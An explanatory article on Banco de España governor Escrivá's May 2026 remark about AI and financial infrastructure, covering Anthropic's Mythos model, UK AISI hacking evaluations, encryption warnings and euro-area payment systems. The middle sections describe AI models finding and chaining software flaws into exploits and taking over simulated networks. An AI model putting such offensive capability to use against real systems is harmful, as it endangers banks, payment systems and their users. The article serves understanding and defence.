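# José Luis Escrivá's May 2026 call to reassess financial infrastructure because of AI

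## What Escrivá said on 9 May 2026, and where

José Luis Escrivá, governor of Spain's central bank, the Banco de España, closed a conference on Latin America on 9 May 2026 with a speech titled *Capital flows, exchange rates, and geopolitics* (Escrivá, 2026). He said that recent developments in artificial intelligence (AI) "force us to reassess the robustness of our financial infrastructure and our cybersecurity". He later said that new technologies need central banks as "ultimate guarantors", and that private stablecoins, a form of digital money issued by companies, cannot anchor the monetary system. Most of the speech, which was about 1,200 words long, covered other topics. News outlets took up the AI sentence at once, because banks and regulators were already uneasy that spring about what the newest AI models could do to the software that finance runs on.

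A central bank issues a country's money, sets interest rates and usually runs or oversees the systems banks use to pay one another. In the countries that use the euro, the European Central Bank (ECB) in Frankfurt shares this work with the national central banks, and together they form the Eurosystem. Financial infrastructure means the shared systems people and firms use to make, clear and settle payments and securities trades, along with the technology those systems run on. Settlement is the final transfer of money or securities that discharges an obligation.

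Banks mostly use central bank money for that last step. This means banknotes and the balances that banks hold at the central bank, both of which are claims on the central bank. The money in an ordinary bank account is a claim on a commercial bank. If a customer of one bank pays €100 to a customer of another, then in the simplest case the first bank's balance at the central bank falls by €100 and the second bank's rises by the same amount. This settles the debt between the two banks, so the payment no longer depends on the first bank staying solvent.

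A stablecoin is a digital token that a private company issues and aims to keep at a fixed value against a currency, usually one dollar per token. The issuer normally holds reserve assets to back that value. In an article on stablecoins, the Banco de España points out that they have no central bank behind them and can lose their fixed value against the currency. The bank puts the largest euro stablecoin, EURC, at close to $500 million. Lagarde (2026), in *Stablecoins and the future of money*, put the whole stablecoin market at more than $300 billion.

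### One governor and twenty-odd colleagues

Escrivá has led the Banco de España since 2024. The post gives him a seat on the ECB's Governing Council, which consists of the six members of the ECB's Executive Board and the governors of the euro-area national central banks. The Council sets interest rates for the euro area and takes the main decisions about the payment and settlement systems that the Eurosystem owns. According to his official diary (Banco de España, 2025), Escrivá was in Frankfurt on 19 November 2025 for the Council's 591st meeting. The next day he attended the General Board of the European Systemic Risk Board, the EU body that monitors risks to the financial system as a whole.

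So he belongs to the bodies that would order or recommend a euro-area review of financial infrastructure. That makes his opinion worth reporting, but does not make it policy. The Governing Council decides collectively, and the central banks of the Eurosystem are bound by those decisions, not by a member's speech. Council members give speeches most weeks and disagree in public about interest rates and much else. Some of the coverage of 9 May nonetheless treated Escrivá's opinion as the ECB's position.

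As head of the Banco de España, Escrivá could have announced that his staff would re-examine a system, but he did not.

### The forum at Roda de Bará

Escrivá spoke at the first LatAm Economic Forum, which the Banco de España held on 8 and 9 May at its premises in Roda de Bará, near Tarragona on the Catalan coast. According to the Banco de España (2026), governors and deputy governors came from 20 central banks and supervisory authorities in the Americas, Europe and Asia, along with senior people from six international organisations and researchers from ten academic institutions. The central bank governors of Brazil, Colombia, Peru and Venezuela were among them. The 120th meeting of governors of the Center for Latin American Monetary Studies (CEMLA), the region's association of central banks, was also held at the forum. Escrivá chairs CEMLA's governing board.

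Spanish banks' business in Latin America gives Spain a reason to host the forum. In a blog post about the event, the Banco de España reports that about a quarter of Spanish banks' total assets are in Latin America, and that in 2025 the region produced half the earnings of the two main Spanish banks operating there. The central bank names two models for the forum: the symposium that the US Federal Reserve System has held at Jackson Hole, Wyoming, since 1982, and the ECB's forum at Sintra, Portugal.

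The forum's programme kept to its title, "Capital Flows, Exchange Rates, and Geopolitics". The Banco de España's agenda lists a keynote on stablecoins by Christine Lagarde, the ECB's president, followed by sessions on tariffs and geoeconomics, exchange rates and monetary policy, managing capital flows, and tariffs again. No session dealt with AI or cybersecurity. Escrivá said in his closing speech that technology had "emerged as a cross-cutting theme". That was true of payments, since Lagarde's keynote was almost entirely about them and CEMLA had its own session on linking payment systems across borders. It was not true of AI, so no panel at the forum prompted his remark about it.

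### Tariffs, coercion and choke points

Escrivá organized the speech around two forces that he said are changing the world in which central banks work: a new geoeconomic order and a shift in the technology underlying money, payments and finance. Geoeconomics is the use of trade and financial ties to get political results. He discussed it first and at much greater length than technology.

Escrivá argued that governments often design tariffs and sanctions as if no one else would respond, but other countries, firms and households adapt. When a country makes trading with it less attractive, its trade weakens, while trade among other regions can grow and trade agreements that had been stalled for years begin to progress. The long-run effect may differ considerably from the immediate one and can even work against the policy's aims. He added that tariffs have most of their effect through financial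 markets. They change the value of existing assets and debts, investors move their money, and exchange rates and asset prices change before the trade figures do.

Escrivá then made the point most relevant to infrastructure, that geoeconomic pressure depends on "choke points rather than tariffs as such". He used the term for a node that is tightly controlled and hard to replace. Both conditions must hold, because a supplier with a large market share has little leverage over customers who can switch quickly, and a component with no substitute gives no leverage if hundreds of independent firms make it. He said, "Where control is high and substitutability is low, interdependence becomes vulnerability". He placed the important choke points in finance, technology, platforms and critical inputs, and said the strategic question was "how easily each can be substituted".

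Escrivá presented the idea as a finding of the forum, and it was not original to him. The agenda that Machado (2026) reposted in *1st LatAm Economic Forum* lists the Stanford economist Matteo Maggiori as speaking on "Geoeconomic pressure" on the Friday. *Understanding Geoeconomics in a Volatile World*, an overview from the following month (Maggiori and Schreger, 2026), traces the idea to Albert Hirschman, who argued in 1945 that lopsided trade gives the less dependent side power over the other. A country that controls an input others need can threaten to withhold it, and may never have to do so if the threat is believable.

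Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger find in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation* that a dominant country's power grows disproportionately as it nears control of the whole supply. The intuition is that if a supplier with a share *s* of some input cuts it off, the remaining suppliers must expand to 1/(1 − *s*) times their old output to fill the gap. They have to double output if the share was 50%, produce five times as much if it was 80%, and twenty times as much if it was 95%. Reducing a supplier's share from 95% to 80% therefore removes most of the difficulty, while reducing it from 50% to 35% changes rather little. Clayton and colleagues argue that countries could gain much security with little overall fragmentation by diversifying in the few sectors where a dominant power controls nearly everything. They estimate that American geoeconomic power rests on financial services and Chinese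 power on manufacturing.

The think tank CNAS (2025) defines a choke point more narrowly, as one where a single nation holds the dominant position. It names the US financial system, including the dollar and the network of banks and payment systems around it, as the most important choke point. Escrivá did not say who has to be in control, but his list includes platforms, which companies run, so a private firm with no close rival would seem to fit.

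Escrivá did not connect choke points with AI. The owner of a choke point may shut others out, whereas the danger of a weak computer system is that an intruder may get in. A payment system can carry both risks. If nobody can replace it, whoever controls it has leverage, and it also does the most damage when someone breaks it.

### The sentence on AI

Escrivá opens the technology part by describing "an unprecedented wave of technological change" that is remaking economies "but also bringing new risks". The next sentence, which is 20 words long and begins with "For example", is about AI. He turns to payments in the sentence after that and does not mention AI again.

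Escrivá's wording was careful. A call to reassess the robustness of financial infrastructure implies that an earlier assessment is out of date, but not that the infrastructure is weak. He did not say that AI had made payment systems unsafe, or that anyone had used it to attack one. "Force" is the strongest word in the sentence, because it presents the reassessment as necessary rather than optional. But he did not say who should carry it out, how, or by when. He named no AI model or company and announced no review.

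The English text of Escrivá's speech appears to be his own wording. The bank's repository holds the speech in two files, whose names mark the English text as the original and the Spanish one as a translation.

The words "us" and "our" in the sentence on AI are ambiguous. In the opening lines, "we" means central bankers, since Escrivá speaks of how central banks should understand "the environment in which we operate". Just before the AI sentence, "our economies" includes practically everybody. Just after it, "our payment system" appears in a passage on Lagarde's keynote, where it most naturally refers to the euro area. The AI sentence could therefore be about the Eurosystem and the systems it runs itself. It could also be about central banks generally, which would suit an audience of governors from three continents, or about the whole financial sector, including commercial banks.

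If "us" means the Eurosystem, Escrivá was calling on a public body to check its own infrastructure, and one can later ask whether it did. If he meant everyone in finance, the sentence is closer to general advice, and no single institution could be said to have followed or ignored it. The text doesn't make clear which he meant, but a speech he gave on 19 June favours the broader reading.

### Stablecoins and trust

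Escrivá followed Lagarde on payments. He said innovation is compatible with keeping "the core monetary and settlement functions within the central bank domain", and with central bank money remaining the basic anchor of the payment system. The anchor is the money into which other kinds of money must be convertible at full value. A euro in a bank account is worth a euro because the holder can exchange it for a banknote, and because banks settle with one another in balances at the central bank.

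He then linked the two halves of the speech through trust. He said central banks supply trust in uncertain times, and he called it one of the most valuable public goods they provide.

In the geoeconomic half, trust means credible monetary policy. If people believe that a central bank will keep inflation low, they do not raise every price and wage in anticipation when the currency falls, so only part of the shock passes through to inflation and the exchange rate itself moves less. Escrivá said the forum's discussions had shown this. He also told his audience of central bankers that, in a world of short-termism, central banks are "best equipped" to design policies with long-term consequences in mind.

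In the technological half, trust means backing by central banks. Central banks need to take up new technologies, he said, "but these technologies also need to rely on central banks as ultimate guarantors". He seems to have meant new technologies of money and payment, since his next paragraph is entirely about stablecoins. Taken literally, the phrase would also include AI, which he had mentioned a few paragraphs before, but it is hard to see what it would mean for a central bank to guarantee an AI model.

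Escrivá said the stability of stablecoins rests on "contingent confidence in their backing", meaning holders' belief that the reserves exist and that the issuer can sell them fast enough. Such confidence "can vanish at the very moment it is most needed", since in a panic many holders ask for their money back at once. He concluded that stablecoins "cannot anchor the monetary system" and that no private instrument can replace what central banks provide. He said stablecoins cannot fill this role "by their nature", which leaves no obvious room for better reserves or stricter rules to change the answer. He did not say that they will fail or that governments should ban them.

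Escrivá does not mention AI in this part of the speech, which is a little odd. People trust central bank money partly because the systems that move it keep working. If AI does oblige central banks to reassess how robust those systems are, then keeping central bank money as the anchor will take some work too. Escrivá made his points about AI and the anchor a few paragraphs apart but did not connect them.

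The rest of the speech, about a third of it, is on Latin America. He said the region had slowly built trust over the last two decades, citing credible central banks, mature inflation targeting and flexible exchange rates that absorb shocks. He also warned against complacency, because growth remains modest and monetary policy can do little about supply shocks. Investment funds and other non-bank firms increasingly drive capital flows, he said, and "faster, more opaque digital channels" may come to do so as well, which would make sudden reversals more likely. He ended by hoping for closer cooperation between the institutions in the room, which is the closest the speech comes to a call for action and is not specific to AI.

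### How the remark travelled

Most people who came across the sentence did so in the news. Bloomberg reported it the same day, and PYMNTS's *ECB Governor Sounds Warnings on AI and Stablecoins* (2026) relayed Bloomberg's account. The quotations are accurate, but Bloomberg supplied the context, placing the remark alongside fears about Mythos, an AI model from the American company Anthropic, and concern that financial firms outside the United States had too little access to it. Escrivá may well have had these concerns in mind, but he did not say so.

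PYMNTS also changed the sense in its opening line, writing that Escrivá "wants bankers to test their infrastructure" for AI-related threats. This replaced "us" with bankers and "reassess" with "test". The headline calls him "ECB Governor", an office that does not exist, since the ECB has a president. The article later describes a report that the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency, a US bank regulator, had issued two days before the speech. That report did contain instructions, which a hurried reader could easily attribute to Escrivá, to use multifactor authentication, install software fixes promptly and use AI in defence.

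Market Briefs' *The ECB Wants A Finance Infrastructure Review. AI Is Why* (2026) went further, with a headline that presents one governor's sentence as a demand by the ECB. According to its summary, Escrivá said that central banks need to review the strength of financial infrastructure. According to its main text, he told the audience that the ECB must rethink its own. Near the end, the newsletter correctly says that he laid out no specific changes, which fits poorly with the headline.

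Market Briefs also reported that he "defended" the central bank's role as the backstop against trouble from stablecoins, meaning the institution that steps in when a stablecoin gets into difficulty. This is close to what he said, but stronger. Escrivá complained that stablecoins have no such institution behind them, and he did not offer them one. He said that new technologies need to rely on central banks, which describes what those technologies require. "Defended" suggests he was saying what central banks or governments should do against a rival. He may believe that too, but he did not say it in that sentence.

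The Banco de España'sblog summary of his closing remarks mentioned Latin America's resilience, the warning against complacency and the appeal for cooperation, but not AI or stablecoins. The omission is limited evidence because the post is about Latin America, but the bank would probably have mentioned a review of financial infrastructure if it had just announced one.

### What he said before and after

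Escrivá (2025) had already made most of the stablecoin argument in a speech on 18 September 2025, and its origin had nothing to do with AI. He said that 99.8% of stablecoins by value track the dollar, that they lack the ultimate backing of central banks, and that they weaken public money's role as the system's anchor. He called trust the final pillar of any monetary system and drew this lesson from the nineteenth century, when private issuers supplied money.

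His emphasis on AI did change. When he opened a technology laboratory in Barcelona on 6 March 2026, he treated AI almost entirely as a tool for improving the bank's own economic analysis, supervision and information for the public (Escrivá, 2026, *Inauguration of the Applied Technology Laboratory and Experimentation Department*). He mentioned security once, in a list of questions that AI raises, alongside data protection and accountability. He said nothing about AI as a means of attacking banks or payment systems. Nine weeks later, that was the only thing about AI he mentioned. The contrast proves little by itself, because an opening ceremony is not an occasion to dwell on danger, but Anthropic had announced Mythos in between.

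Escrivá made a fuller statement on 19 June in Madrid, to Spain's three banking associations. In *Discurso de apertura*, Escrivá (2026) spent most of his time on simpler regulation and the EU's unfinished banking union. Towards the end he named three areas that called for vigilance in Spanish banking, which were lending standards, the property market and, last, technology. He said that AI, dependence on technology suppliers and growing cyber threats are changing the nature of operational risk, the risk of loss when systems or processes fail. Supervisors cannot watch for this bank by bank, he said, because many of the threats are systemic and affect shared infrastructure, technology supply chains and "mechanisms of trust" common to the whole system. This passage links AI, infrastructure and trust. Because it is about shared systems and addresses the banks directly, it supports the wider reading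 of "us" in the May speech.

Escrivá also said that banks should keep competing for customers but could naturally cooperate on cybersecurity, responsible AI, operational resilience (the ability to keep critical services running, or restore them quickly, after a failure or an attack) and some common technology. The Banco de España would take part as an institutional partner as well as a supervisor. In the same speech he promised banks that national reporting requirements would shrink by about half, so he was evidently not proposing new ones. He said the digital euro, a planned electronic form of central bank money for the public, would keep central bank money working as an anchor of trust in a digital economy, with private services built on top of it.

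In Madrid, Escrivá said more about where the danger lies than he had at Roda de Bará, but again he announced no review, set no timetable and named no AI model.

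## The AI developments behind the remark

In early May 2026, the obvious candidate for Escrivá's "recent developments" in AI was Claude Mythos Preview (Mythos), a general-purpose model that Anthropic had announced on 7 April. Anthropic did not put it on general sale because it was so good at breaking into software that the company wanted better safeguards first. Escrivá's claim that AI forces a reassessment depends largely on how much Mythos and its rivals had changed what attackers can do.

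### From a flaw to an attack

A vulnerability is a flaw in software or hardware that someone can use to break into a system or disrupt it. An exploit is a tool or technique that uses a vulnerability, and a patch is a software change that removes the vulnerability. Any large program contains vulnerabilities that nobody has noticed. Until recently, people found them by reading the code, which takes skill and a lot of time, or by running automated tools. Fuzzers, the best known of these tools, feed a program millions of random inputs and detect crashes. They tend to miss flaws that appear only when several unlikely conditions coincide.

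A language model can work more like a human researcher. It reads the code, guesses where something might go wrong, runs the program to check, and tries again if the guess was wrong. Its operator can run many copies side by side and leave them working overnight. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026), which announced a scheme for sharing Mythos with selected organisations, gives the example of FFmpeg, which many other programs use to handle video. Mythos found a 16-year-old flaw in a line of FFmpeg's code that automated tools had run five million times without detecting the problem.

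An attack often needs more than one flaw, because browsers and operating systems have several layers of defence. An intruder who gets through one layer may still be confined to a part of the system where there is little to steal or break. Getting out takes a second flaw, and taking over the whole machine may take a third. Few people could combine flaws this way, which gave systems some protection. Cheng, Lucas and colleagues (2026) write in *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* that Anthropic's main concern in its internal tests was that Mythos could combine flaws into complete attacks as well as find them.

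Models also shorten the time between the discovery of a flaw and its misuse. When a software maker publishes a patch, anyone can compare the old code with the new and see roughly where the flaw was. Systems are then exposed until they install the patch, a period that Xiao, Abbott and colleagues (2026) call the "patch gap" in *Measuring LLMs’ impact on N-day exploits*. They argue that these known flaws are in some ways more dangerous than undiscovered ones, because the patch is a guide to the bug. A skilled researcher used to need days or weeks to work back from a patch to an exploit, which gave users some time to update.

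### What Anthropic reported in April

Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) published Anthropic's evidence in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* on the day of the announcement. They reported that Mythos could find and exploit unknown flaws in every major operating system and web browser when a user told it to. The oldest flaw it found was 27 years old and let an attacker remotely crash machines running OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. A thousand runs on OpenBSD cost less than $20,000 in total and produced several dozen other findings. Anthropic engineers with no formal security training asked the model overnight for a way to take over a machine remotely and had a working exploit by morning.

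The comparison with earlier models is clearest for the Firefox browser. Anthropic's previous best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had found a set of flaws in Firefox, which the browser's makers then patched. In Anthropic's tests, Opus 4.6 turned those flaws into working exploits twice in several hundred attempts. Mythos succeeded 181 times and got part of the way another 29 times. But Carlini and colleagues note in a footnote that the target was a test version of the browser without its sandbox, which confines an intruder, or its other layers of defence. The result shows a large improvement in skill at one stage of an attack, but it does not mean that Mythos had 181 ways into a Firefox user's computer.

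Anthropic also ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects, whose code anyone can read, and graded the worst failure each model could cause. Mythos took full control of ten fully patched programs, while Opus 4.6 and the smaller Sonnet 4.6 never got that far. In another case, Mythos used published information about two known flaws in Linux, the operating system that runs most servers, to take complete control of a machine. That took under a day and cost less than $2,000.

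The FFmpeg flaw was not critical, and Carlini and colleagues thought it would be hard to exploit. Mythos also found a flaw in software that separates cloud customers' systems on a shared machine, but could not turn it into a working exploit.

They say that Mythos gained the skill through general improvements in coding, reasoning and working independently, and that Anthropic did not train it specifically for any of this. If so, other companies' models would acquire the same skill as they got better at programming, whatever Anthropic decided about its own.

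The claim about scale was harder for outsiders to check. Carlini and colleagues said they had found thousands more flaws of high or critical severity. Human experts had reviewed 198 of the model's reports and agreed exactly with its severity rating in 89% of them. But software maintainers had fully patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws, so Anthropic could not responsibly describe the rest. For some of them it published hashes, digital fingerprints that would let it prove later that it had held a particular document in April, though Carlini and colleagues acknowledged that a hash proves nothing about the document's contents.

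### Who could use Mythos

Anthropic restricted access to the model through Project Glasswing, which was meant to let defenders find and fix flaws in important software before attackers had a comparable model. Eleven outside organisations joined at the launch, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the Linux Foundation and JPMorganChase, the only bank. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software got access. Anthropic promised up to $100 million in free use of the model and $4 million in donations to open-source security groups.

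Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2 June 2026) reported that the company's roughly 50 initial partners had found more than 10,000 flaws of high or critical severity, and that it was adding about 150 organisations. According to Engadget's *Anthropic expands its Claude Mythos preview to more partners*, the new partners included power, water, telecoms and healthcare providers, and Anthropic estimated that for most partners, a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. The company would still not release the model widely without "highly robust safeguards".

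*Anthropic’s Mythos Preview* (2026), by the advisory firm SingerLewak, discusses a reported case of unauthorised access to the restricted model that involved one of Anthropic's outside suppliers. By 29 April Anthropic had not named the supplier or explained exactly what went wrong. Banks outside the United States already worried about being left out, and the possibility that an intruder had gained access before them was unlikely to reassure them.

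### What independent testers found

The most important outside evidence came from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that has tested models' hacking skills since 2023. Its *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes two kinds of test. In "capture the flag" exercises, a model has to find and exploit a weakness in a target system to retrieve a hidden piece of text. No model could complete the expert-level exercises before April 2025, but Mythos completed 73% of them. On the easier "apprentice" exercises, UC Today's *Is Claude Mythos All It’s Hyped Up to Be?* puts its success rate above 85%, broadly similar to other leading models.

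The difference was larger in the second kind of test, in which a model has to carry out a whole attack. AISI built a simulated company network called The Last Ones. Taking it over requires 32 steps, from first looking around to full control, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours. Mythos was the first model to complete all the steps, which it did in three of its ten attempts. It averaged 22 steps, and Opus 4.6, the next best model, averaged 16. Mythos failed to complete AISI's simulated industrial network, Cooling Tower. It got stuck in the part made of ordinary office computers, so the failure is weak evidence about its skill with industrial equipment.

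AISI's networks had no active defenders and lacked many of the usual defensive tools. Models were also not penalized for actions that would set off alarms in a real company. These conditions matter for interpreting the three successes. At a 30% success rate, an attacker who can retry freely would have about an 83% chance of getting through at least once in five independent attempts. On a monitored network, however, an early failure might alert defenders, who could stop the next attempt. AISI concluded that Mythos could at least attack "small, weakly defended and vulnerable enterprise systems" on its own once someone had given it access to the network. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against well-defended systems.

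A few days after Escrivá spoke, AISI published results for a newer version of Mythos. Shah (2026), in *Anthropic Claude Mythos cyber capabilities advance rapidly in new AISI tests*, reports that it completed The Last Ones in six of ten attempts, up from three, and Cooling Tower in three of ten. With so few attempts, the rise could be partly luck, but no model had completed Cooling Tower before. The Decoder's *New Claude Mythos becomes the first AI model* reports that in November 2025 AISI estimated that models' hacking ability was doubling every eight months, and by February 2026 it had shortened that estimate to 4.7 months. Mythos and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 both beat even the faster trend, though AISI could not tell whether this was a lasting change or a single jump.

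### The case for doubt in May

At the time of the speech, a sceptic could fairly point out that most of the striking evidence came from Anthropic, the company selling the model. Anthropic had already announced what partners would pay for Mythos once the free credits ran out, and describing a model as too dangerous to sell freely is also good publicity for its maker. Outsiders could not examine most of the flaws. In *Is Mythos as Dangerous as Anthropic Claims?*, Quinn took AISI's uncertainty about well-defended systems as a reason to think the question was still open. Jowers (2026), in *Mythos or mirage*, from the security consultancy Airbus Protect, told security teams to focus on the operational burdens of such tools rather than the marketing.

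The commercial motive is real, but outside evidence supported some of the claims. The maintainers of OpenBSD, FFmpeg and Linux had patched the flaws in Anthropic's main examples, and AISI had found the same jump in ability with its own tests. The sceptics were right that there was a gap between these results and a successful attack on a large bank or payment system, and nobody had published a test that came close to such an attack.

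Another objection was that Mythos was not much of a break with the past. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, argues that models had already shown sophisticated hacking skills throughout 2025 and that Opus 4.6 was a notable jump in February 2026. This weakens the case for treating one product as a turning point but does little to weaken Escrivá's case for reassessment, since steady, fast progress is a reason to reassess systems regularly, and arguably to have started sooner.

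### From test results to real attacks

Good test results show what a model can do under conditions the testers chose. Finding flaws in real software shows that the skill carries over to programs people use, but a flaw may be in code that no attacker can reach, or behind other defences. Only successful attacks show actual harm, and they are the hardest to count because victims often keep quiet and investigators may not be able to tell whether the attacker used AI.

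Carlini and colleagues reported flaws and exploits, and AISI reported tests, so neither showed how often attackers have used AI against real organisations. AISI said it would track how well AI finds flaws in real systems.

According to Xiao and colleagues, much of the real-world harm comes from flaws that are already public but that some users have not yet patched. If so, finding and reporting more flaws does not by itself make anyone safer. More patches also give attackers more flaws to exploit, unless users install them quickly.

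In the spring, maintainers fixed software flaws much more slowly than AI models found them. By the time of the April announcement, they had patched fewer than 1% of the potential flaws Anthropic had found, and by June the Glasswing partners had more than 10,000 serious ones to deal with. Anthropic's process adds some delay because people check the most serious reports before sending them on, to avoid swamping maintainers. But each flaw remains a risk until it is fixed, since someone else with a similar model can find it independently.

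Some of the abilities that worried people in April were already publicly available. Carlini and colleagues had found serious flaws almost everywhere they looked with Opus 4.6, which anyone could buy, and they described other companies' leading models as extremely competent at finding flaws too. Mythos stood out because it could write exploits reliably, and access to that ability is now wider but still controlled. On 6 October Anthropic announced three levels of access for security professionals who qualify. All three include a newer model, Claude Mythos 5.1, with looser filters on dangerous requests.

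Ordinary customers do not get those looser settings, but the models they use are probably at least as skilled as Mythos was in April. GPT-5.5 was close behind Mythos within about a month. If ability continued to double every 4.7 months, a leading model in December could handle tasks about three times as long as one in April. Protection therefore depends increasingly on companies' filters, which do not cover models that attackers can download and run on their own machines.

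### Encryption

El Plural's *España ante la amenaza de la IA* (2026), published on 5 December, raised a different fear, that AI could break current encryption. It described a race against time to protect Spain's banks, hospitals and state secrets, and reported that US warnings about the risk were speeding up the country's plans to renew the digital security of its public administration.

The US agencies had been more careful. Matishak and Martin (2026) report in *Feds* that the National Security Agency (NSA) and two other US cybersecurity bodies issued a joint statement on 2 December. The agencies said AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "the security of some cryptographic systems currently in use", but that these "do not present an immediate and widespread threat to that cryptography". They did not say which systems they meant. UK officials also saw no immediate threat, and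 Geller (2026) reports in *Cybersecurity experts urge calm as government encryption warnings spark confusion* that experts said there was no evidence that AI had cracked modern encryption.

The NSA separately told the operators of America's most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to post-quantum cryptography, which is designed to withstand quantum computers. Such computers could one day solve the mathematical problems on which much of today's encryption rests. The NSA listed several older methods for removal, including some that websites use widely, but did not say that anyone had broken them. It suggested larger versions of established methods as a stopgap. In Anthropic's *Joint statement on transition to post-quantum cryptography* (2026), eight technology companies backed the US government's call for a faster move.

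Some people who knew more sounded more worried. Tsai (2026), in *NSA Post-Quantum Cryptography Advisory*, quotes Matthew Prince, the head of the internet company Cloudflare, who said he had been briefed and that "it's a big deal". Prince advised people to assume the problem affects anything using RSA or elliptic-curve cryptography, which together protect much of the internet. Soghoian (2026), in *Silence at NIST, Panic on X*, criticised the US government for not saying which encryption is weak, leaving people to panic without solid information.

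A few days before the warning, Anthropic had published AI-generated results on lattices, the mathematical structures behind some of the new post-quantum standards. It said the results had no practical consequences for today's systems but "lower our long-term confidence in structured lattices". Matishak and Martin could not establish whether the agencies were referring to this work. The NSA still recommends the lattice-based standards. Organisations therefore have to replace old methods with new ones that may themselves need replacing, which is why *NSA urges faster move to quantum-resistant encryption* (Otto, 2026) stresses the ability to switch methods quickly.

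Finance relies on cryptography for digital signatures as well as secrecy. A computer uses these signatures to check that a payment instruction really came from the bank named on it. If an attacker could forge them, false payments might look genuine. Nothing the agencies said in December implies that anyone can do this. They gave a reason to replace cryptography sooner, and El Plural's wording goes well beyond that.

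### Whether attackers or defenders gain more

Carlini and colleagues expect defenders to come out ahead in the long run, after a difficult transition. They compare language models with fuzzers, which some people feared would mainly help attackers but which became a standard tool for making software safer. Defenders have the advantage of being able to check their code before releasing it, and the skills that let a model exploit a flaw also help it write a patch. Anthropic was gloomier in an earlier draft blog post that leaked. According to Platformer's *Why Anthropic’s new model has cybersecurity experts rattled*, the post predicted a wave of models able to exploit flaws "in ways that far outpace the efforts of defenders".

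The two predictions can both be right, because they cover different periods. What happens in between depends mostly on how fast organisations install fixes. A model may find a flaw in an hour, but someone still has to write the patch, test it and install it on every affected machine, while an attacker needs only one that was missed. Anthropic's figures from April suggest that AI was then helping people find flaws far more than fix them.

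A large payment system is a much harder target than the networks on which AISI tested Mythos, because it has staff watching for intruders and several layers of defence. But it runs on the kinds of operating systems and shared software in which the models keep finding flaws. Carlini and colleagues advise organisations to turn on automatic updates wherever possible. Banks are understandably slow to do this for their most important systems, because a faulty update can stop payments as effectively as an attack.

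## What counts as financial infrastructure, and how an attack could spread through it

Escrivá did not say which systems he meant by "our financial infrastructure". The term covers a long chain of organisations, most of which the public never deals with. Together, an ordinary card payment and a share trade pass through nearly all of it.

### A card payment and a share trade

Suppose a customer in Madrid pays €40 by card. The shop's terminal sends the request to the shop's payment provider, which passes it to a card scheme such as Visa or Mastercard. The scheme sets the rules for the payment and forwards the request to the customer's bank, which checks the account and approves the payment. This takes a second or two. The approval is a promise to pay, and no money has yet moved between the banks.

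The scheme, or a payment system working for it, then adds up what the banks owe one another, a step called clearing. If bank A's customers have spent €10 million in shops that use bank B, and bank B's customers have spent €9 million in shops that use bank A, then A owes B €1 million. Some schemes settle these debts through accounts at a commercial bank. Banks that settle in central bank money do so in T2, the Eurosystem's system for large payments.

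The customer would notice at once if the scheme's network failed, because the card would stop working. If T2 failed for an afternoon, the card would probably still work, but the banks would build up unpaid debts to each other.

A share trade takes longer. When a fund buys €1 million of shares on an exchange, a clearing house (formally a central counterparty) buys the shares from the seller and sells them to the fund, so neither side has to worry about the other going bankrupt before the trade is complete. Two business days later, the trade settles at a central securities depository, which keeps the definitive record of who owns the shares. Most euro-area depositories settle on a shared Eurosystem platform, TARGET2-Securities (T2S), which moves the shares and the cash at the same moment. This arrangement, called "delivery versus payment", means that nobody hands over shares without getting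 the money.

T2S gets most of the cash it needs to settle trades from T2. If a buyer is short, a central bank can automatically lend the difference against securities. The ECB's *TARGET Services Annual Report 2025* puts transfers from T2 to T2S at about €304 billion a day, and automatic credit paid for 13% of the value of trades settled against cash. A fault in T2 can therefore hold up share trades even if T2S is working. The European Commission has proposed that, from 11 October 2027, trades settle after one business day instead of two, which would leave less time to recover from a fault.

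### The systems the Eurosystem runs

T2 and T2S are two of the four TARGET Services. The others are TIPS, which settles instant payments around the clock, and the Eurosystem Collateral Management System (ECMS), which since June 2025 has kept track of the assets that banks pledge when they borrow from the central bank. The ECB's annual report gives these figures for 2025:

| System | What it handles | Daily average | Availability |
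|---|---|---|---|
| T2 | Large and urgent payments | 431,067 payments in euro, worth €1,933 billion | 99.8% |
| T2S | Securities trades | 922,533 transactions, worth €1,101 billion | 99.8% |
| TIPS | Instant payments | 2.7 million payments in euro, worth €2.2 billion | 99.99% |
| ECMS | Collateral for central bank credit | 6,087 transactions; €1,579 billion of collateral held | 99.96% in critical hours |

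T2 settles payments worth as much as the euro area's annual output in about eight working days. TIPS handles six times as many payments as T2, but together they are worth about a thousandth as much. Although T2 settles large transfers between banks, half of its payments are below €6,770, and nearly two-thirds are payments that banks make for their customers, including salaries and pensions.

T2 can fail for an entire working day and still meet the ECB's availability target, as it did in 2025, when its availability was 99.8%. The system is open for 22.5 hours on each of about 255 days a year, so the target of 99.7% allows roughly 17 hours of failure. The availability figure also excludes partial failures, such as those that stop only payments from clearing houses and other outside systems.

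The central banks of Germany, France, Italy and Spain run T2 and T2S together with the ECB, according to Reuters' *How Europe dodged a payment disaster in 10 hours of tech meltdown* (2025). The Bank of Spain, which Escrivá heads, therefore helps operate the two most important systems, so the word "our" in his call was literally true of them.

### Which parts are hard to replace

Escrivá's test for a choke point is whether something is tightly controlled and hard to replace. He used it to discuss geoeconomic pressure. He did not apply it to the parts of the payment system or to attacks with AI, so using it that way extends his idea. Sorting the infrastructure by who runs it is useful because the answers are quite different for the Eurosystem's own systems, the systems it only oversees, and banks and their technology suppliers.

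T2 clearly meets both conditions. The Eurosystem controls it completely, and no other system can settle nearly €2 trillion a day in euro central bank money. EURO1, a private system for large payments, participates in T2, as do 31 retail payment systems, 18 securities settlement systems and 14 clearing houses. More countries are coming to depend on it. Denmark began settling payments in its own currency there in April 2025, and on 25 November 2026 the ECB (2026) announced an agreement for Sweden to join. Since the Eurosystem is the euro area's own public authority, nobody abroad can use T2 to put pressure on euro-area banks, and the risk to them is that it fails.

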